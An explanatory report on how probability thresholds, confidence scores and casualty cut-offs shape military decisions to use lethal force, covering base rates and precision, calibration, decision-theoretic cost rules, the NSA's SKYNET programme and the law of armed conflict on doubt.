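# Probability Thresholds in Decisions to Use Lethal Force

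## What does it mean to use lethal force on a probability threshold?

In decisions to use lethal force, a probability threshold is the level of confidence above which armed forces treat a person or an object as a target. NATO and the United States describe this level in their doctrine as "reasonable certainty". Software that scores people, vehicles and buildings lets a commander set it as a number instead. People have to choose that number and decide what happens to those who score just above it.

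*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, uses a fictional strike to show how such a threshold works. (A "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it.) An army is watching a town in enemy territory. It tracks a phone into a disused community centre, where the phone sends a text that translation software renders as "launching soon". The army's system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo. The system has already scored the town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy's forces, and Christo's score is seven. The army counts anyone with a score of seven or above as an enemy fighter, provided an analyst confirms. The analyst has three minutes to review evidence that includes a couple of Facebook posts, six phone calls to enemy soldiers and three trips past an enemy base. The analyst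 doesn't speak the dialect, runs out of time and confirms without reading the rest of the file.

Christo's seven is a score, a number that expresses how closely a person or object resembles a known target. The threshold, also seven here, is the lowest score at which the system marks someone as a target. If Christo is a shopkeeper whose cousins joined the fighters, he is a false positive, a civilian wrongly marked as a target. A real fighter who stays off social media and scores a five is a false negative, a target that the system fails to mark. If the army raises the threshold to nine, it will probably spare more shopkeepers and miss more fighters. If it lowers the threshold to five, it will catch that fighter but also many civilians who only have friends among the fighters.

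*An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) gives figures for this trade-off in detecting damage from satellite data. The researchers wanted nine in ten of their damage alerts to be correct, and a cut-off of 0.655 achieved this, but at that setting the tool found only 46.5 per cent of the damage. Nobody was using the tool to choose whom to kill, but the same trade-off applies to that choice. The researchers also could not tell from the figure 0.655 alone that nine in ten alerts would be correct. They had to test the tool on places where they already knew the answer. Similarly, Christo's seven does not mean a 70 per cent chance that he is a fighter. The chance may be higher or lower, and the analyst cannot tell which from the screen.

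### The steps of a strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divides targeting into six phases, beginning with the commander's objectives and ending with an assessment of results. A 2009 briefing by the US military's Joint Staff, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, follows nearly the same cycle. In both, somebody nominates a target, others establish what it is, a commander approves the strike, a unit attacks, and analysts assess what happened. A probability threshold can apply at every step, and it serves a different purpose at each.

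At the nomination stage, the threshold determines how many candidates are listed. In the fictional town, software that looks for unusual activity in satellite images has flagged twelve sites in a month. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a real system that ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A nomination kills nobody by itself, but a low threshold can give analysts more names than they can properly check.

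Christo's seven belongs to the identification step. NATO requires "positive identification", which it explains as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a valid military objective. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, examined this step in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which RUSI published about nine months into that war. He explained that a recognition model would attach a percentage of certainty to each person it identified as a militant, and that the Israeli military "likely" has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted. If the system is good, a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, but a low one could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Sylvia wanted other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, to corroborate any identification that was not nearly certain, and preferably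 those that were.

The approval step adds a different kind of limit, on expected civilian casualties. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction that newer rules have since replaced, used a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value". This is a casualty allowance, meaning the number of expected civilian deaths (and, in the American estimate, injuries) up to which a given level of command may approve a strike. A strike expected to exceed the value could still go ahead with approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules for that operation delegated the decision to someone lower. Software can add further settings to this step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a targeting tool that lets the user choose how far from the target to look for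 civilian sites and how many such checks to run.

The facts may change before the attack. NATO lists criteria that a target must meet before forces engage it, including limits on the error in its location and on the age of the last sighting. In the Airwars story, a drone's vision software labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait, which adds a new classification that could also be wrong, minutes before the bomb hits. The process is faster in what NATO calls dynamic targeting, in which forces engage targets that were not ready in time for the planned list, usually within the current 24 hours.

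Assessing a strike afterwards also requires a standard for how much evidence it takes to record a dead person as a civilian. This assessment is the only step that can reveal whether the earlier thresholds were sound. Airwars (2026), in a joint investigation with *The Independent*, examined the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom an American airstrike killed in Iraq in February 2024. An American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Yet a military spokesperson told the investigators that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is right, nobody can determine whether a score contributed to a death like his.

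### Three numbers that are easy to mix up

Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure that the man in a certain house is an enemy commander. They expect a strike to kill two civilians next door, and the bomb works as designed 95 per cent of the time. The first figure measures confidence in the target's identity, the second measures expected harm to bystanders, and the third measures the weapon's reliability. If a briefing officer calls the strike "95 per cent reliable", that figure describes only the bomb, and by the analysts' estimate there is still a 20 per cent chance that the man is not an enemy commander.

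The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing lists five questions for an officer to answer before an attack. The first is whether the officer can positively identify the object. A separate, later question is how many civilians the attack will probably injure or kill. That estimate is the area affected, multiplied by the usual number of people per unit of area and by a "casualty factor" of either 1.0 or 0.25, which depends partly on how close the people are to the blast. Twenty people in a café on the outer edge would count as five casualties.

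That sum leaves out Christo, or the man in the house. It counts only the people around the target and takes the target's identity as settled. The invented strike passes under a casualty allowance of three because the estimate is two. But there is a one-in-five chance that the man is himself a civilian. Counting him raises the expected civilian deaths to 2.2, assuming the bomb works and kills him. The average also hides a worse problem. If he is a civilian, the strike kills three civilians and no commander, so there is no military gain to weigh against their deaths.

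The estimate also leaves out weapon failure. According to the 2009 briefing, the method does not account for malfunctions, delivery errors or unknown passers-by, and the 2015 instruction warned commanders not to take its results for "an exact science". Sylvia adds that the word "precision" can mislead. Armies defend strikes by pointing to their "precision munitions", but a munition's precision is only its likelihood of hitting the point it was aimed at, even if that point is the wrong house. In statistics, precision is the share of those marked as targets who really are targets. The satellite researchers fixed this share at 90 per cent, and this report uses "precision" in the statistical sense from here on, except in the names of weapons.

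### Words and figures

"Seven or above" is a numerical threshold, while "reasonable certainty" and the "near certainty" in American policy on strikes outside active war zones are verbal ones with no official percentage. The two verbal thresholds also apply to different questions. Reasonable certainty, in both the NATO and the American definitions, concerns the identity of the target. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon told the reporter Charlie Savage in writing that near certainty meant near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. An officer could therefore be nearly certain that no bystander is present and still have misidentified the target.

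### Who acts after the threshold

The software in Christo's case is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that American military headquarters around the world have adopted such systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Among older technologies, automated air defences come closest to this, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes, though they work only in narrow conditions and within limits people set in advance.

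With a decision-support system, a person looks at the case after its score has crossed the threshold, whereas an autonomous weapon applies conditions that people set beforehand. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, drew the line in Task & Purpose "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". That line may be shifting. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

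Human review after the threshold is met can still add very little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that worked with Airwars on the Christo story. In the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she says people are prone to accept an algorithm's recommendations "without corroborating that evidence". The temptation is stronger when reviewers have three minutes and can't read the dialect.

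### The law, and the quarrel

Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply to decisions to use lethal force. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. NATO requires a legal assessment on these points before any engagement in an armed conflict, and notes that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to hit. Each duty involves judgements under doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as one particular threshold.

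One criticism of killing by threshold is that it turns human approval into a formality. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Conversation's *Gaza war*, in a passage about target-generating systems such as Lavender, quotes an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who said he gave each target 20 seconds and had "zero added value as a human". The official American position is the opposite. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

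The other objection is that thresholds devalue life. Once a headquarters has set an acceptable error rate or number of bystander deaths, people may no longer think they have to justify deaths within that limit. Sylvia, in his RUSI commentary, notes that fixed casualty values are controversial because they value some lives over others. At worst, he writes, the targeting process reported in Gaza amounts to "a systematic devaluation of Palestinian lives".

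The argument against both is that an explicit standard restrains killing better than an unstated one. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, defended casualty cut-offs on this ground in Defense Daily. Without one "or something like that", she said, there is no "forcing mechanism" to make commanders talk about which civilian deaths they will accept. Her reasoning about casualty allowances also applies to Christo's score. An officer who writes down "seven" has to explain why the answer wasn't eight, and an investigator can later count how many of the people given a seven were civilians.

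## What does a figure such as 90 per cent actually tell the person deciding?

Suppose a briefing officer tells a commander that a targeting system is "90 per cent accurate". The officer may mean that the system finds nine in ten of the enemy's fighters. He may mean that it is right about nine in ten of the people it scores, including the civilians it correctly leaves unmarked. Or he may mean that nine in ten of the people it marks are fighters, which is called its precision. A system can find most of the fighters, be right about almost everybody and still produce a list full of civilians. A commander deciding about one marked man needs to know the precision, and usually much else besides.

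### From error rates to precision

In an invented district of one million adults, 20,000 are fighters, a base rate of 2 per cent. The army's system finds 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore marks 16,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians. Of the 25,800 people on the list, 16,000 are fighters, so the precision is 62 per cent and nearly four in ten of those listed are civilians.

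An error rate of 1 per cent has such a serious effect because there are 49 civilians for every fighter. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The system classifies 98.6 per cent of the million adults correctly, but a system that never marked anybody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

Now suppose that only 5,000 of the million are fighters, perhaps because the others have left for another front. With the same error rates, the system marks 4,000 fighters and 9,950 civilians, and precision falls to about 29 per cent. Nobody has changed the software, and nothing on the analyst's screen would reveal the drop. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of fighters the system finds and f the share of civilians it wrongly marks, then

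precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A manufacturer can measure s and f in a test. The base rate depends on the place and the month, and in a war nobody knows it exactly.

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, the mathematician Pollanen (2026) worked out how good a system would have to be to overcome a low base rate, using American tools that predict which defendants will commit violence if a court releases them before trial. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is s divided by f. In the invented district it is 80. Before any scoring, the odds that a given adult is a fighter are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 80 makes them 80 to 49, which is the same 62 per cent as before. For a precision of 90 per cent the odds must reach 9 to 1, so the ratio has to be at least 9 × 49, or 441. A system that still found 80 per cent of the fighters could then wrongly mark at most 0.18 per cent of the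 civilians, which would still put almost 1,800 of them on the list.

Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. An army's system could have a higher ratio, since recognising someone who already belongs to an armed group may be easier than predicting a crime, but the ratio would have to be far higher.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) calculates that a system can flag many innocent people even when it requires many suspicious signs at once. In its example, a system checks 1,000 facts about each person, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion, but the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average by chance, and in a city of a million innocent people about 226 will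 match at least 15. This calculation assumes that matches are independent. Real matches cluster, as they would for a bus driver whose route passes an enemy office, so the system would flag even more innocent people.

A second check can remove most of the civilians wrongly listed. Suppose analysts review all 25,800 people on the first list, confirm nine in ten of the fighters and reject nine in ten of the civilians. That leaves 14,400 fighters and 980 civilians, a precision of 94 per cent. This is a good argument for using a score as a first filter, provided the analysts have different evidence. If they reread the phone records that produced the score, they will tend to misidentify the same civilians, and if they confirm everyone, precision stays at 62 per cent.

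### The average and the margin

Suppose the army now has a list of 10,000 people and a precision of 90 per cent. That figure is an average over people against whom the evidence varies a great deal. The list might consist of 6,000 people who are 98 per cent likely to be fighters, 3,000 who are 85 per cent likely and 1,000 who are 57 per cent likely. The expected number of fighters is then 5,880 plus 2,550 plus 570, which makes 9,000, or 90 per cent of the list. But an officer who applies the 90 per cent figure to someone in the last group will think the chance that this person is a civilian is 10 per cent, when it is 43 per cent.

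The bottom thousand are also the people whose fate depends on where the threshold is set. Raising it just enough to drop them would spare 430 civilians but also 570 fighters. The average doesn't show whether that is a good trade, and it changes very little after a bad one. If a headquarters wants more targets and lowers the threshold to admit another thousand people, half of them civilians, the average falls only from 90 to 86 per cent. Measuring accuracy near the threshold requires checking a sample of cases from just above it, because a sample of the whole list will consist mostly of easy cases.

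### Calibration

The example assumed that the army knew who was 57 per cent likely to be a fighter and who was 98 per cent likely. It knows this only if its scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match outcomes, so that nine in ten of the cases rated 90 per cent prove correct. Christo's seven out of ten was not a probability, and even scores that look like probabilities often aren't calibrated.

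Tests of civilian software show how far a system's stated confidence can be from its accuracy. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models that return a probability with each decision, reports that Google's Gemma model was 98 per cent confident on average but right 79 per cent of the time. A model called Vega-27B averaged 51 per cent confidence and was right 78 per cent of the time. A threshold of 0.9 would let through nearly everything from Gemma and far less from Vega. An army that replaced one system with another and kept "0.9" in its rules would have changed its standard for killing without anybody deciding to.

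Some confidence scores are too coarse to support a fine threshold. In *Beveridge* (2026), five general-purpose language models each gave the same, maximal confidence to between 23 and 67 per cent of their answers. No threshold can separate these answers from one another, and for every model fewer than 95 per cent of them were correct. Anyone who required 95 per cent reliability could therefore not have delegated any decisions to these models.

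Engineers can recalibrate a score by counting how often a stated 0.9 was right in cases with known answers, then replacing it with that rate. A commander can then read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the system is right. But Pollanen proves that the usual methods don't improve the system's ability to tell fighters from civilians. These methods change the scores but keep people in the same order, so at the corresponding threshold the system marks the same people as before.

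Calibration is also a property of groups. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that people with the same score can have different true probabilities, scattered around the group's average. Suppose a system gives a thousand men a score of 0.9. Half live near a barracks, where 99 per cent of them are fighters, and half live near a market, where 81 per cent are. The average is 90 per cent, so the score is perfectly calibrated, yet a man near the market is nearly twice as likely to be a civilian as his score suggests.

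Surveillance can produce such gaps. Pollanen models two groups with equal shares of real offenders. The police watch one group more closely, so they record more "risk factors" against innocent people in it. The tool's precision is lower for that group, and in one illustration with invented settings it is one-sixth as high. Something similar could happen to civilians in a district where an army flies more drones and intercepts more calls.

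In war, the known answers for testing calibration come from intelligence files that may be wrong. Suppose a tenth of the "known fighters" in an army's files are really drivers, cousins and landlords. The system learns to look for them too. When the army tests it against the same files, each one it finds counts as a success, so repeating the test will never reveal the error. If 90 per cent of the people the system marks are labelled "fighter", and a tenth of those labels are wrong, the true precision is about 81 per cent (assuming that nobody labelled a civilian is a fighter).

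Tests also go out of date. Fighters who learn that the army tracks phones will swap them or stop using them. Civilians fleeing a bombardment share phones, sleep in unfamiliar houses and travel at odd hours, which the system may have learned to treat as suspicious. Even in peaceful conditions, confidence scores can become unreliable when the material changes. One *Beveridge* model, given a kind of support request it had not been trained on, assigned a confidence of 0.8 or more to 98.8 per cent of its answers. Of those answers, 88.3 per cent were right, and the model's stated confidence was roughly ten points too high.

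If only the base rate has changed, the army can correct for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), on medical tests, explains that users of a calibrated system can work out how to move the threshold when the mix of cases changes. In the invented district, evidence that justified 90 per cent confidence with 20,000 fighters present justifies only about 70 per cent with 5,000. But the army has to know that the others have left, and the correction fails if those who stayed have changed their habits.

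Even if the number is sound, the person deciding still has to interpret it. Researchers know little about how people respond to calibrated scores compared with uncalibrated ones, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025).

### Doubts that multiply

A score usually covers one question, such as whether a person resembles a fighter, but a strike depends on several. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that they have the right man, 90 per cent sure that the phone they are tracking is still his, and 85 per cent sure that he is in the building. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three things are true is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.69, which leaves nearly one chance in three that at least one is false. To be 90 per cent sure overall, the analysts would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each.

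The doubts may well be connected. A man who gave away his phone because he knew the army was hunting him has probably left the house too. When failures tend to occur together, the combined chance is higher than 0.69, though it can never exceed 0.85, the lowest of the three figures. When they tend to occur separately, it is lower, and can be as low as 0.65. Analysts can avoid the problem by answering each question on the assumption that the earlier answers were right. For example, they can estimate how likely the man is to be at home if he is the right man and the phone is his. Multiplying figures produced this way is always correct, which may not be true of three percentages from three different offices.

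Mistakes about the phone or the building can also kill the wrong people. The strike kills whoever now carries the phone if the man has passed it on, or whoever stayed at home if he has gone out.

### What a threshold implies about costs

How sure is sure enough? Decision theory answers by comparing the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the marked man is a fighter, C_wrong the cost of killing a civilian and C_miss the cost of leaving a fighter alone. If the army strikes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Striking is cheaper when

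(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

One can also use the rule to work out how a given threshold weighs a wrongful killing against a missed target. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad. A threshold of 0.9 implies that one wrongful killing is as bad as nine missed targets, 0.95 as bad as nineteen, and 0.99 as bad as ninety-nine. A commander who follows the rule accepts the ratio his threshold implies, even if he has never thought in these terms.

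The lowest probability at which an army will strike indicates how it weighs a wrongful killing against missed targets. In the list of 10,000, the army was willing to strike people who were 57 per cent likely to be fighters. For those strikes to make sense under the rule, a wrongful killing can count for no more than about 1.3 missed targets. The average probability on the list was 90 per cent, which could wrongly suggest that the army counts a wrongful killing as nine missed targets.

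The rule needs good probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold does not guarantee error rates when the scores are overconfident or badly calibrated. It also criticises such methods for forcing a yes or no in every case, with no option to abstain.

That second objection matters a great deal in war, where an army can often keep watching, wait for the man to leave the house, or try to capture him. A proof in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds a third option, manual review with a fixed loss. There are then two thresholds instead of one, with review for everyone between them. Suppose that a wrongful killing counts as a loss of 9, a missed fighter as 1 and another day of surveillance as 0.3. Without the surveillance,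 the army should strike when the probability that the target is a fighter is above 0.9. With it, the army should leave people alone below 0.3, keep watching up to about 0.97, and strike only above that. The proof assumes that the review never makes a mistake, which no army can promise, and a target may escape in the meantime. Still, an alternative with a small loss raises the level of confidence that killing requires, so an army that considers only bombing now or never will set its threshold too low.

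C_miss is hard to pin down for a related reason. It should measure the harm from leaving this particular man alone. A rocket crew about to fire may kill people within minutes, whereas a clerk in the same organisation may never hurt anyone, and his superiors may replace him within a week if he dies. The rule also lowers the threshold for important targets, although a man's resemblance to somebody important hardly seems to weaken his claim not to be killed. If missing a senior commander does ten times as much harm as missing an ordinary fighter, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.47, and the army may bomb a man who probably isn't the commander.

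Suppose the army is certain of the target's identity and still considers each civilian death as bad as nine missed targets. It should then refuse to strike an ordinary fighter if it expects such strikes to kill, on average, more than one bystander for every nine fighters. An army that demands 0.9 on identity but accepts one dead bystander per fighter weighs civilian deaths very differently in the two cases. It might defend this by saying that aiming at a civilian by mistake is worse than killing one as a side effect. That position is respectable, but it needs an argument beyond the formula.

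A deeper objection is that the rule puts a person whom the army kills and a person whom it fails to protect on the same scale. Many moral philosophers think that killing an innocent person is worse than letting someone die at another's hands. One can try to capture this by raising C_wrong, which raises the threshold. Some would reply that the innocent person has a right not to be killed, which no number of missed targets can outweigh. Taken strictly, that would rule out almost every strike, since identification is never certain. So anyone who believes in such a right and also thinks that some wars are permissible needs to explain how much risk of violating it is acceptable, which again means arguing for a threshold.

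### SKYNET

Real figures from an American intelligence programme show most of these problems. The Intercept (2015) reported on slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), date from June 2012. In them, analysts asked whether they could use a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders to find other phones that people used in similar ways. They had records for about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan and derived 80 features of calling and travel from each. According to a companion presentation that The Intercept quoted, the signs that interested them included trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls.

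The analysts had seven known courier phones, each a pairing of a phone number with a SIM identity. They hid one at a time, trained the software to distinguish the others from ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it ranked the hidden one. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, assuming that none belonged to a target. Results depended on the choice of comparison phones. An early detector had error rates of 10 to 20 per cent in initial experiments but did much worse against phones that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

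A better method, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. That rate depended on setting the threshold where the system missed half the known couriers. Among 55 million phones, it would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The analysts then added training examples and cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still produce about 4,400.

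The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so they don't show how many of those flagged would be real couriers. If there were 1,000 courier phones, the improved system would find 500 of them along with the 4,400 false alarms, for a precision of about 10 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take some 79,000 courier phones, which is an absurd number. The likelihood ratio, 50 per cent over 0.008 per cent, is still 6,250, about fourteen times what the invented district required. If the slides are right, the system was extremely discriminating, and its precision would be low because al-Qaeda's couriers are extremely rare.

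The system may not have been so discriminating. The additional training examples came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". Analysts extracted the phone numbers and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report because its owner is a courier's brother, and choosing examples for their interesting travel trains the software to pick out interesting travel. A separate measure of how highly the system ranked the hidden couriers got slightly worse after these examples were added, though with so few known couriers, neither change is strong evidence.

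The analysts also ran the system on the full 55 million. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", or under NSA surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The analysts called the results preliminary but took them as a sign that they were "on the right track". The results suggest that the system was picking up something. But the other 479 phones were not under surveillance, and the 21 that were did not necessarily belong to couriers.

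The highest scorer among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda. He "absolutely" denied it to The Intercept, which noted that he already had a watch-list number, so the score can't have been what first brought him under suspicion. A reporter who meets militant leaders may well travel and use his phone much as their couriers do. If he was telling the truth, the analysts drew a false conclusion from a real resemblance the system had found. They presented his score as a success for the system because their own files listed him as a member.

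Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the best-known critic of the programme after an Ars Technica investigation. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* he argues that there were far too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the test was worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The second objection seems not to apply to the couriers, because the analysts withheld each courier from training in turn. The slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 ordinary phones used for training were also used for testing. Ball made a milder criticism to SC Magazine that is hard to dispute. He said that the algorithm was good, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

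The evidence doesn't support the suggestion in some coverage that the software was choosing people for drones to kill. Popular Science, which repeated the figure of 99,000 false alarms, also cited a count of 3,994 people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004, so the government clearly wasn't bombing everyone the system flagged. A second set of slides, summarised in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), pairs the automated analysis with "analytic triage", which suggests that people sifted the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such metadata was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

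A SKYNET score could still contribute to a death. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* describes SKYNET as a way of finding new people to watch, some of whom might later become drone targets. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", though he was speaking of metadata in general. None of these accounts traces a particular strike to a SKYNET score. The NSA declined to answer when The Intercept asked how it used information about the people the programme identified.

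## Does the law set a number, and should it?

The law of armed conflict sets no figure for how likely it must be that someone is a fighter before an army may attack them. It relies on words such as "doubt", "feasible" and "reasonable", and states and lawyers disagree about how much certainty those words require. A number could settle the part of this disagreement that comes from vague language. Much of the rest is a dispute about values, over whether an army may act on weaker evidence when the target is more important.

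### The rule on doubt

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), attackers must consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts many of these provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

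If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and no army applies that standard. Schmitt and Schauss, an international lawyer and an American army lawyer, argue that this reading would contradict everything states have done since the principle of distinction took shape. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977, Australia proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain wanted the presumption to end once attackers had reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments and left the meaning of "doubt" open.

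Lawyers do agree on a minimum standard. Three participants in the conference concluded in an influential commentary that attackers must not act on "mere speculation", and the American manual on the law of war contains a similar rule. But that standard is very low. Christo's six phone calls to enemy soldiers and three trips past an enemy base amount to more than speculation, even though one would expect the same of a taxi driver with cousins in the army.

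States have explained how they read the rule above that floor, mostly in ways that give commanders discretion. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation. Schmitt and Schauss point out that these caveats make the amount of acceptable doubt depend partly on military circumstances. A British officer whose troops are under fire may act on weaker evidence than he would need if they were safe.

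The American position has moved towards the Protocol. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed that position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual doesn't specify how strong that information must be, and still leaves this to the commander's good-faith judgement.

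The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came closest to setting a general test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. For a conviction, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

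The Galić test, "reasonable to believe", is a standard for criminal conviction, so it resolves doubt in favor of the accused, whereas Article 50 resolves it in favor of the civilian. An attack can therefore breach the rule on doubt even if no prosecutor could prove a crime. An army that adopted the Galić test as its everyday standard would be planning strikes that fall just short of criminal liability.

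These words still rule out some uses of lethal force. In the invented district with 20,000 fighters among a million adults, the system's list had a precision of 62 per cent. If an officer knew only that a man was on the list, there would be a nearly four in ten chance that the man was a civilian. It would be hard to call that doubt insubstantial. At 99 per cent precision, few governments would see an obstacle. Between those figures, two conscientious officers could reach opposite decisions on the same file, and each could cite a manual in support.

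### Should certainty depend on the target's value?

Schmitt and Schauss think that looking for a fixed line is a mistake. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They express this as a comparison:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and V_UH is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object. P_DE, the probability of achieving the desired effect, is the chance that the identification is correct, multiplied by the chance that the attack kills, multiplied by the degree to which the death would produce that effect. P_UH, the probability of the harm, is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the attack kills.

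For a person, the chance that the attack kills is usually the same on both sides, so it cancels out. Write p for the chance that the identification is correct and n for the link between the death and the desired effect. The condition then becomes

p > V_UH / (V_UH + n × V_DE)

This improves the cost rule from decision theory by adding the factor n. If wrongly killing a civilian again counts as 9 and removing an ordinary fighter as 1, the threshold is 90 per cent only if the fighter's death has its full effect (n = 1). If his group can replace him so quickly that n is only 0.5, the attacker must be about 95 per cent sure. For a commander whose removal is worth 10, the threshold rises from 47 to 64 per cent if n is also 0.5.

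Schmitt and Schauss decline to name any threshold, and they warn that nobody can measure the value of an attack's effect precisely enough to apply their formulas mechanically. But the 47 per cent follows from the structure of the comparison, whatever the units. If the target is valuable enough, the formula permits an attack on somebody who is probably a civilian. They accept something close to this when they write that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite a "significant likelihood of misidentification".

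That is difficult to reconcile with Article 50. A man who is 53 per cent likely to be a civilian is surely a case of doubt, and the article makes no exception for men who might be important. Schmitt and Schauss reply that the law already accepts such balancing in the proportionality rule, which allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because proportionality limits the harm to bystanders from an attack on a lawful target. It does not help decide who is a lawful target, a question the treaty handles with a presumption instead of a balance.

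Their claim that the required certainty varies with circumstances is better supported. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, took a similar view in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, telling decision-makers to consider the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would probably cause. A sentry with two seconds to decide cannot meet the standard expected of headquarters staff who have watched a house for a month. The main disagreement is therefore over whether the target's rank should also affect the required certainty when the situation is not urgent.

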